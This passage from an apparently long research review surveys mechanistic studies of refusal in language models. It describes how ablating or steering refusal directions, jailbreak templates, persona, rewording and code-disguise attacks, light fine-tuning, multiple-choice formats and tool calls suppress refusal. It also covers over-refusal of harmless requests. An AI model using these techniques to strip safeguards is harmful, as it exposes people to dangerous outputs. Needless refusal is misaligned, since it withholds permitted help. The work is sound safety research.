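| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction worked well in all three models, so the different kinds of refusal seem to share a component. One direction can cover most refusals if researchers compute it from varied examples, but examples from a single category give a poor estimate of the shared component.

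The low figures for single categories are puzzling. Joad and colleagues took their Llama directions from the same layer and token position as Arditi and colleagues, whose ablation sharply reduced that model's refusals of harmful requests. About a third of the pooled prompts had nothing to do with harm, which is too few to account for the gap. Joad and colleagues also report that, when they tested each category separately, ablating a safety direction suppressed most safety refusals but left 30 to 50 per cent of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety. These results are hard to reconcile with the low figures, although in both cases a direction computed from harmful requests missed part of what produces other refusals.

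To look for the shared component, the team used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. In Gemma's layer 20, 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. The team interprets these as a common core of refusal, with rarer features adding each category's style. The core may be smaller than this overlap suggests, because a list of 1,000 probably includes many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

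### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

The eleven categories differ in topic and phrasing as well as in the reason for refusing, and any of these differences could make their directions differ. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, for example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and another for a real person's private number, which it should not give. Each is paired with a control prompt that has the same wording but asks about a target for which the model can properly give an answer.

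Subtracting the average activation on the controls gives one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. The researchers compared the two directions in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. This is higher than most of the similarities Joad and colleagues found between categories, so topic and phrasing probably explain some of the separation in the earlier study. Choosing the layer with the highest similarity also raises the figure.

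Son and colleagues add that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them. But this is not further evidence of sharing, because it follows from the cosine similarity $c$:

$$\text{projection onto the midline} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

For $c = 0.70$ the formula gives 0.92, and for $c = 0.79$ it gives 0.95.

They also trained classifiers on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was right on 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts. One trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50. It may have learned to detect invented names, for example, which would not help with private or dangerous requests.

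Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and that later layers represent the reason, such as uncertainty or a safety policy. The similarity of the two directions fits this account, but it would also fit a shared signal that something is wrong with the request, which the model might represent before refusal is determined.

### Whether a model refuses and how it words the refusal

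The directions for different categories of refusal differ more clearly in the wording they produce. Joad and colleagues asked a model how to steal from an elderly woman while steering it with different directions. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made it reply that an AI is incapable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. Safety directions led to replies about crime and morality.

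They then classified 25 steered replies for each direction. In Gemma, every reply under the direction for treating the model as human cited the model's limits, while every reply under the direction for general harmful requests cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. In Llama, the direction for treating the model as human most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to change how a model words a refusal without changing its decision to refuse. They used prompts asking Gemma-2-9B to reveal its system prompt or safety guidelines, which it already declined to do. They added the difference in mean activation between harmful and ordinary prompts to the layer-20 activation of the last token before the reply.

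At twice the direction's natural strength, the rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. The model still declined more than 80 per cent of the prompts by the researchers' count. When asked for its guidelines, it described itself as an AI assistant before the intervention, but afterwards it declined on the grounds that the information might harm people. The effect was similar but weaker in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B.

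The decision may have changed more than the count shows, because the count includes evasive replies as refusals. A language model used as a judge labelled 35 per cent of the unaltered replies as deflections. Adding the harmful-content direction may therefore have turned some evasions into outright refusals as well as changing the vocabulary. The test also used only ten prompts.

Counting phrases caused the opposite problem in one of their ablation tests, where it mostly recorded a change of style as a loss of refusal. Removing features linked to questions about the model itself cut the refusal rate on those questions from 100 to 35 per cent by phrase count. By the judge's assessment, formal refusals fell only from 65 to 40 per cent, deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent, and the model disclosed little more than before.

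Khindkar and Povarova also tried the reverse, adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference between the two effects as roughly tenfold, but the increases were 2.5 and 7.8 words per 100 tokens, a ratio of about three. That ratio is also uncertain because the two word lists differ in length.

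### Transfer across 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed in one language works in others. They machine-translated the English prompts from Arditi and colleagues into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. For each language they tested 572 harmful requests, translated the replies into English and used an automated classifier to judge whether the model had complied.

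The models were initially safer in some languages than in others. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that three of them complied with before any intervention.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

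Ablating the English direction cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate in English from 99 to 2 per cent. In Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, it also greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as broadly, bringing compliance near or above 90 per cent in every language where the model had normally refused.

As a stricter control than a random direction, the team ablated two other differences in means between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama, taken from different layers or token positions. One left English refusals at 100 per cent, and the other reduced them to 55 per cent while doing much more damage to the model's general abilities. The loss of refusal therefore depended on which direction they removed.

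Transfer was weakest for Yoruba. A direction computed from Yoruba prompts had little effect in most other languages, perhaps because the models refused too few Yoruba requests to give a clear average. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba. Ablating the English direction still raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57 to 87 per cent.

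Models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others, even if the languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues propose that this is because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so the direction is only weakly active. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. But the score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German or Chinese, and Llama complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba, so the score alone cannot explain the differences.

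A further intervention gives the proposal better support. The team took harmful requests that the models had not refused, in six languages, and shifted their activations towards those of refused requests by the average difference between the two groups. This restored refusal in at least 75 per cent of cases for every model and language tested. The refusal mechanism still worked in these languages, but the original requests had not triggered it.

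The English direction also controlled refusals that open with "Ich" in German or an apology in Korean, so it seems to act before the model settles on particular words. This matters because Arditi and colleagues selected the candidate direction that most reduced words such as "I" at the start of a reply, which could have tied it to the Assistant's usual wording. The result doesn't show whether the direction works for other characters, because the Assistant was the speaker in every language.

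### Transfer from transformers to other architectures

All the models so far use attention to bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. A state-space model instead maintains a running summary, called a state, and updates it at each token. In simplified form,

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $h_t$ is the updated state, and the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the input to add. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether such a model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, has the same refusal direction as the transformers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

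They could not simply copy the direction across, because the seventh number in one model's activations has no connection with the seventh in another's. They ran the same prompts through both models and looked for the rotation $Q$ that best matched the paired activations $x_i$ and $y_i$:

$$\min_Q \sum_i \lVert Q x_i - y_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad Q^\top Q = I$$

A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it can turn one model's activations to line up with the other's but cannot stretch or bend them to fit. A more flexible map might construct the target model's refusal direction even if the source model had no equivalent.

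The researchers first tested whether a classifier for harmful requests trained in Llama still worked when rotated into Falcon-Mamba. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier scored 1.00. When they held out the hardest category of prompts, it scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of a classifier trained in Falcon-Mamba itself. The score fell to 0.33 when they fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs, with different prompts in the two models, so the transfer depended on the same prompts being arranged similarly in both models.

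To test refusal itself, they rotated the refusal direction into each target model and removed it there. As a control, they passed a random direction through the same map and made it orthogonal to the target's own refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got unsafe replies. RWKV-6 is another recurrent model, and Zamba2 combines state-space layers with attention.

| Target model and location | Source model | No intervention | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
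|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The evidence that a refusal direction transfers between architectures is strong for Falcon-Mamba. Removing the model's own refusal direction led to unsafe replies to 41.5 per cent of requests. Removing the direction from Llama worked about as well, and removing a random direction had no effect. More than half the requests still did not produce an unsafe reply after either refusal direction was removed, so this model's safety may depend less on one direction than that of the transformers Arditi and colleagues studied.

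The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker. The random direction alone led to unsafe replies on almost a third of requests, which suggests that the model is easy to disrupt. Only the remaining 22 percentage points are evidence of an effect specific to the refusal direction. In Zamba2, removing the direction from the state-space output had a very large effect, but removing it from the attention output raised unsafe replies by only about 8 points, which Bosco and Srinivasan do not consider decisive.

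They also found that a direction's effect depends on whether it is computed from a layer's new output or from the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba, a direction computed from the new output reduced the success of one attack from 98 to 6 per cent, whether they added it to that output or to the residual stream. With a direction of the same size computed from the residual stream, the attack's measured success was 100 per cent, and they report that such directions tend to reduce the text to repetition. Directions from the residual stream could work at low strengths, which may be why Arditi and colleagues had succeeded with them in transformers. Even the direction computed from the new output was less effective when the attack used persona role-play.

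## Recognising harm and refusing as separate steps

The prompts that Arditi and colleagues used could not distinguish recognising harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They conclude that these models represent harm mainly at the last token of the request, and refusal at the assistant-start tokens that follow it.

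### Refusal without the assistant-start tokens

The idea that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps came from a test by Zhao and colleagues. They deleted the assistant-start tokens, so that each of three models had to begin its reply straight after the request. All three then refused fewer harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal rate with assistant-start tokens | Refusal rate without them |
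|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models still refused most of the requests, so refusal does not depend entirely on these tokens. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format, since developers train chat models on complete templates. The test suggested that something relevant to refusal happens at the assistant-start tokens, but it did not show what that is.

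### Requests where harm and refusal disagree

To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues looked at the models' mistakes, because harm and refusal always occur together when a model replies correctly. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused. The harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. Llama-3, for example, would not explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

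At each layer and position, they computed the average activation $\mu_H$ for refused harmful requests and $\mu_B$ for answered harmless ones. They then scored the activation $h$ of each mistaken case:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_B)$$

A positive score means the activation is closer to those of refused harmful requests. The average scores had opposite signs at the two positions.

| Mistaken case | At the last token of the request | At the last assistant-start token |
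|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | closer to answered harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request therefore grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those just before the reply grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. The researchers also checked the tokens between these two positions and just before them, but only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harm in all three models.

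A weakness of measuring harmfulness at the last token of a request is that this token varies, unlike the assistant-start tokens. If the harmful requests in a dataset more often lack a full stop, their average activation will differ for that reason alone. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the last token could explain the projections onto a harmfulness direction in 71 training runs, and stops using that direction as a comparison. Clustering can't rule out this effect of the last token, but an intervention can help.

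### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. Adding this direction to harmless requests made Llama-3 refuse up to 94 per cent of them, compared with 100 per cent for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in Llama-2 and Qwen2.

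In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. This is low compared with the average similarity of 0.57 between refused requests and the refusal direction. But Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions at right angles to each other that all controlled refusal, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that two directions do different things.

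The reply-inversion task tests whether recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. It follows each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and instructs the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm should therefore produce an agreeable word, while a tendency to refuse should still favour "No".

| Request | Steering | Typical answer |
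|---|---|---|
| Harmless | none | No |
| Harmless | towards harmfulness | changes to Certainly |
| Harmless | towards refusal | stays No |
| Harmful | none | Certainly |
| Harmful | away from harmfulness | changes to No |
| Harmful | away from refusal | stays Certainly |

Steering along either direction would make "No" more likely if both directions only promoted the wording of a refusal, and "Certainly" more likely if both represented harm. A low cosine similarity between the two directions is compatible with either possibility, but the steering results fit neither. The results also make it unlikely that the harmfulness direction encodes only punctuation, because changing that would not change the answer to a question about harm.

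The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input. They did so because the refusal direction had almost no effect when added to the earlier tokens alone. This difference also supports the view that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, since only the harmfulness direction changed the answer when added there.

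A later replication only partly succeeded. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered Qwen2.5-14B along a harmfulness direction and reversed 33 per cent of its judgements. The same method reversed 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but none in a follow-up that compared the direction with random ones of equal size. The causal claim is therefore more secure for Qwen than for Llama.

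The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. Steering requests in this category away from that category's own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" every time, but using the direction for political campaigning did so only 32 per cent of the time. A harmfulness direction can therefore miss kinds of harm that were absent from the examples used to compute it.

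### From detecting harm to writing a refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a 2025 forum post by Lee, Breck and Arditi, proposes a sequence that could connect these findings:

1. Early and middle layers work out from the request whether to refuse.
2. Middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across tokens.
3. Later layers turn a strong signal along that direction into the text of a refusal.

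The link from the refusal direction to the reply has the best causal support, which comes from the ablation and addition tests by Arditi and colleagues.

Lee, Breck and Arditi tested the link from the request to the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They took the projection $R$ onto the refusal direction at layer 15 and computed its gradient at layer 5, which gives the change in early activations that would raise $R$ fastest. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose directions $d_i$ best matched that gradient:

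$$\text{relative gradient}_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

The model normally answered a request about how to hug someone. The top features for this request concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, and adding any of them made the model refuse. Adding an "infectious disease" feature to a question about a bacteria experiment also made it refuse, and the refusal mentioned a dangerous pathogen. The researchers added features only at the prompt tokens, so the features could influence the reply only through the model's processing of the request. Randomly chosen features had less effect on $R$.

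The experiment shows that features related to harm can increase the refusal direction. It doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use, because it used three prompts near the border of refusal. A co-author calls them "very cherry-picked" in the comments on the post.

Another experiment suggests that recognising harm takes less computation than refusing. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. With only one pass, a classifier kept 96 per cent of its full-depth score for detecting harm, but the model's refusal score fell to 16 per cent. General damage to the model may have contributed to this fall, since it also became worse at other tasks. With two passes, nearly all its answers were still good enough to count, harm detection was unchanged,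 and the refusal score was 78 per cent.

In models that reason before answering, the process leading from recognising harm to refusing may continue during the reply. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, which often answers harmful requests in Indian languages that it would refuse in English. Adding a harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, made refusal words more likely in nearby layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it at every step of the reply restored refusal for 65 per cent of the harmful requests that the model had answered, and caused refusals for only 4 per cent of harmless ones. A random direction restored refusal for about 13 per cent of the harmful requests.

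The evidence for the middle of the proposed sequence was weaker in Sarvam-30B. Steering along the refusal direction restored at most one refusal in five attempts, so there is little evidence that harm detection acts through that direction in this model. Halving the output of attention in the last layer restored refusal in 54 per cent of cases, so late layers affect whether a refusal appears.

Models may also differ in what information from a request they use to recognise harm. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3-7B and measured how much of the full swap's effect each part reproduced. Swapping 16 directions of moral content instead of three raised this share from 46 to 66 per cent for moral judgements, but it stayed near 25 per cent for refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral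 content affected refusal and judgement about equally. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, too few to measure the difference between the two effects precisely.

The two steps also seem to have different origins in OLMo-3. Its directions for moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the equivalent direction in the base model. Post-training appears to have built most of the refusal step, using existing representations of harm. This qualifies the base-model result from Arditi and colleagues, because harmful and harmless requests can separate along a direction that the base model barely shares.

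### Why recognition and refusal need separate measurements

Zhao and colleagues also classified requests as harmful or harmless using the score at the last token of the request, averaged over layers. They tested this classifier on cases where the model's reply was wrong, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). The table gives the percentage of cases the classifier got right.

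| Case | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with an adversarial suffix, answered | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmful request reworded persuasively, answered | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak template, answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Plain harmful request, answered | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Harmless request, refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |

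Both Llama models answered harmful requests placed inside templates, even though their activations still represented every one as harmful. Persuasive rewording removed this representation more often. A context can therefore prevent refusal with or without disrupting the model's recognition of harm, and the reply alone does not show which has happened.

Fine-tuning can also separate recognising harm from refusing. After training on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, models began to answer other harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed.

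Saying that a model "knows" a request is harmful should therefore mean only that its activations distinguish the request from harmless ones. Role-play studies need to measure this separately from refusal, because when a model complies while playing a pirate, its activations may not have distinguished the request from harmless ones, or they may have done so without the model refusing. The classifier also misses harmful content. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations, the versions built on Llama-3 and Qwen2 caught only about a third of unsafe messages.

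### Training the two signals to stay together

Training might make it harder for attacks to suppress refusal without also suppressing recognition of harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC* with a method called Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. They first examined successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27 of 32, where the model's harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart. A persona attack left the harmfulness signal active but suppressed refusal, while an attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both.

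An attack that rewrites requests had the opposite effect to the persona attack. It suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal direction active. The model still complied, which does not fit well with the proposed sequence, since a strong refusal signal should have led to a refusal. Under both attacks, the harmfulness and refusal signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful reply, but this did not stop it.

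HARC adjusts a model with small added weight matrices. For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the activation's cosine with the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its cosine with the refusal direction at an assistant-start token. The loss is

$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target level. If $m = 0.5$, $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss instead penalises positive values of either cosine. Chua and colleagues apply the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed there. They also train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones.

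The formula adds two separate terms, so it does not make one signal cause the other. Training raises both signals on the same harmful requests, in the hope that they will also rise together on new ones. After training, the persona and rewriting attacks activated both.

The team tested the models against four attacks and on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and CoCoNot. They compared the results with those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals.

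| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest over-refusal | CoCoNot over-refusal | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0 |
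| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7 |

HARC made attacks much less successful, and over-refusal rose only for Llama on CoCoNot, by 0.7 points. Coupling may not explain all of HARC's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, which also lacked the term that preserves predictions on harmless requests. That term could account for much of the difference in over-refusal.

HARC reduced the code attack's success rate only from 35 to 29 per cent against Llama and from 42 to 34 per cent against Qwen. The attack's prompts barely activate either direction, which leaves little for the training to strengthen. Someone with access to the weights can also undo HARC by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically against HARC.

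## Refusal in multiple-choice questions, tool calls and written reasoning

A model may refuse to explain something dangerous in a paragraph but select the same information in a multiple-choice test. Neither request involves role-play, so comparing them shows how much refusal can vary with format when the content stays the same.

### Multiple-choice questions

*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions and found that they were often less likely to refuse when every option was unsafe and none allowed refusal. Adding a refusal option or a safety instruction reduced harmful answers in several of the more capable models. In a small pilot, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to refuse in this format cut the attack success rate for one type of question from 65 per cent to zero.

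Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used ordinary multiple-choice exam questions with one correct answer, from a benchmark of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question with and without its answer options, and sampled several replies to the version without options. Llama refused in about 10 per cent of its replies to that version and Qwen in about 1 per cent.

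When questions were multiple-choice, Llama's most probable next token was almost always an answer letter, even for questions it refused in most of its open-ended replies. Llama chose the correct letter about as often for these questions as for ones it never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows, but gives little evidence about whether it would refuse to share that knowledge.

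The activations also differed between the two forms. The table shows their average cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama, measured at the token that closes the user's turn.

| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused questions, in multiple-choice form | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, in open form | 0.11–0.12 |
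| Plainly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

Measured by cosine with the refusal direction, the open questions lie just over a quarter of the way from the harmless prompts to the harmful ones, and the multiple-choice versions only about 2 per cent of the way. A lower cosine can mean that the activation's projection onto the refusal direction is smaller, or that the activation has grown in other directions. For example, an activation with a projection of 1 has a cosine of 0.11 if its length is 9 and 0.037 if its length is 27. Epifantsev and colleagues report only cosines, so these two effects can't be distinguished from their figures.

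In Qwen, the difference had the same sign, but this result is only suggestive because both cosines were close to zero and only 67 refused questions were available.

### When the letter and the refusal appear

To see how a reply takes shape across the layers, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates the next token that an intermediate activation points towards. If $h^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$, the lens gives token $y$ the probability

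$$p^{(l)}(y) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big)_y$$

The matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ convert the activation into the form it would have after the last layer. LN is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the resulting predictions matched the model's actual output as closely as possible.

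For open questions, the researchers tracked the token "I", which opened 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals and only 1.7 per cent of its other replies. Its probability rose gradually from layer 11 to layer 25. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, while that of "I" stayed near zero throughout. Qwen showed the same contrast in later layers. The near-zero probability of "I" is weak evidence, because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format, and a lens trained only on multiple-choice prompts learns that "I" almost never comes next.

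They then tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing. They scored each attention head by how much it directly promoted the letters A to D, and switched off the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama. On questions that Llama mostly refused when they were open-ended, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, the probability of the letters was harder to reduce, and refusal did not return.

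The Llama result shows that tokens compete for the first position, but not necessarily that these heads suppress refusal. Probabilities sum to 1, so making the answer letters less likely makes other tokens more likely. The heads are also in roughly layers 24 to 31, while the cosine with the refusal direction was already low at layer 11. Later layers cannot change earlier ones at the same token, so these heads did not cause the low cosine. The format seems to weaken the refusal signal in earlier layers and favour the letters in later ones, which would explain why switching off the heads restored so little refusal.

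Finally, Epifantsev and colleagues tested the parts of the multiple-choice prompt separately. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, "I" had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt had no instruction about the form of the answer. Adding a sentence that presented the task as multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05, whether in the system prompt or the user's message. The restriction on the reply therefore affects this probability much more than the list of options does.

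This test also makes it less likely that the effect comes from the character the model was told to play. In the main comparison, the system prompt called the model an "exam assistant" for multiple-choice questions and a "knowledgeable assistant" for open ones. The effect also appeared with prompts that used neither description.

### Tool calls

A tool call is a structured command that another program carries out, such as sending an email or searching a database. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models in five conditions, using the same harmful requests in each. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents.

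In the ordinary conversation condition, the model had no tools and had to answer in prose. The agent prompt condition added a system prompt describing the model as an autonomous assistant, still without tools. In the next two conditions, the model could see the relevant tools but still had to answer in prose, and the system prompt encouraged tool calls in only one of them. In the last condition, the researchers told the model to carry out the request with the tools. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, with the largest overall fall first.

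| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, calls not encouraged | Tools visible, calls encouraged | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
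| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Describing the model as an autonomous assistant had no consistent effect on refusal. Showing it the tools lowered refusal in every model, even when the model had to answer in prose and the system prompt did not encourage tool calls. Showing the tools accounted for 23 to 62 per cent of the total fall in refusal.

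The gap may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because a model without tools may decline a task only because it cannot carry it out. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count replies that cited only a lack of tools, but they did count refusals that gave no reason, which made up 65 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 94 per cent refusal rate in conversation. By the same count, the eight models refused 23 to 61 per cent of harmless requests in conversation. The team also measured refusal differently in the two formats, using a language model to judge prose and a program to check for the harmful tool call.

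Llama-3.1-8B's very low refusal rate also depends on the test. In a test that used the full set of harmful requests and let the models work through tasks over several turns, Llama refused 31.6 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent in a single turn. Most other models changed by only a few percentage points.

A smaller test used 250 scenarios in which a user asked the model to send someone a third party's private information. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6 per cent in conversation to 0.4 per cent with tools. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell only from 34.0 to 29.6 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Tool calls can therefore weaken refusal of other kinds of request, but not equally in every model.

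### Harmful requests remain distinguishable in tool calls

Although refusal fell, the models still contained information about whether a request was harmful, and this information partly transferred between formats. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each format at the last token before the reply. The direction computed from conversation ranked a random harmful tool request above a random harmless one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

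The two harmfulness directions differed, however, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B to 0.71 in gpt-oss-20b. Directions from separate halves of the requests in a single format had cosine similarities of at least 0.94, so sampling noise explains little of the difference.

These cosines do not predict how much refusal falls. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B both had a cosine of 0.22, but refusal fell by 90 per cent of its original rate in Llama and by only 29 per cent in Gemma. In Qwen3-32B the directions were much more alike, with a cosine of 0.61, but refusal fell by 70 per cent, less than in Llama.

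The team could not make the same comparison for refusal directions in most models, because the models answered too few harmful requests in conversation. In the two models where it was possible, the directions from different formats became less similar with depth. In Ministral-3-8B, the cosine between formats dropped from 66 per cent of the cosine within one format to 40 per cent. In Llama-3.1-70B, it dropped from 54 per cent to 25 per cent.

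### A higher threshold for refusal

For each format, Rodríguez and colleagues compared a model's refusal rate with the requests' projections onto a harmfulness direction. They defined the refusal threshold as the projection at which the model refused half the time. In all eight models, the threshold was higher for tool calls than for conversation.

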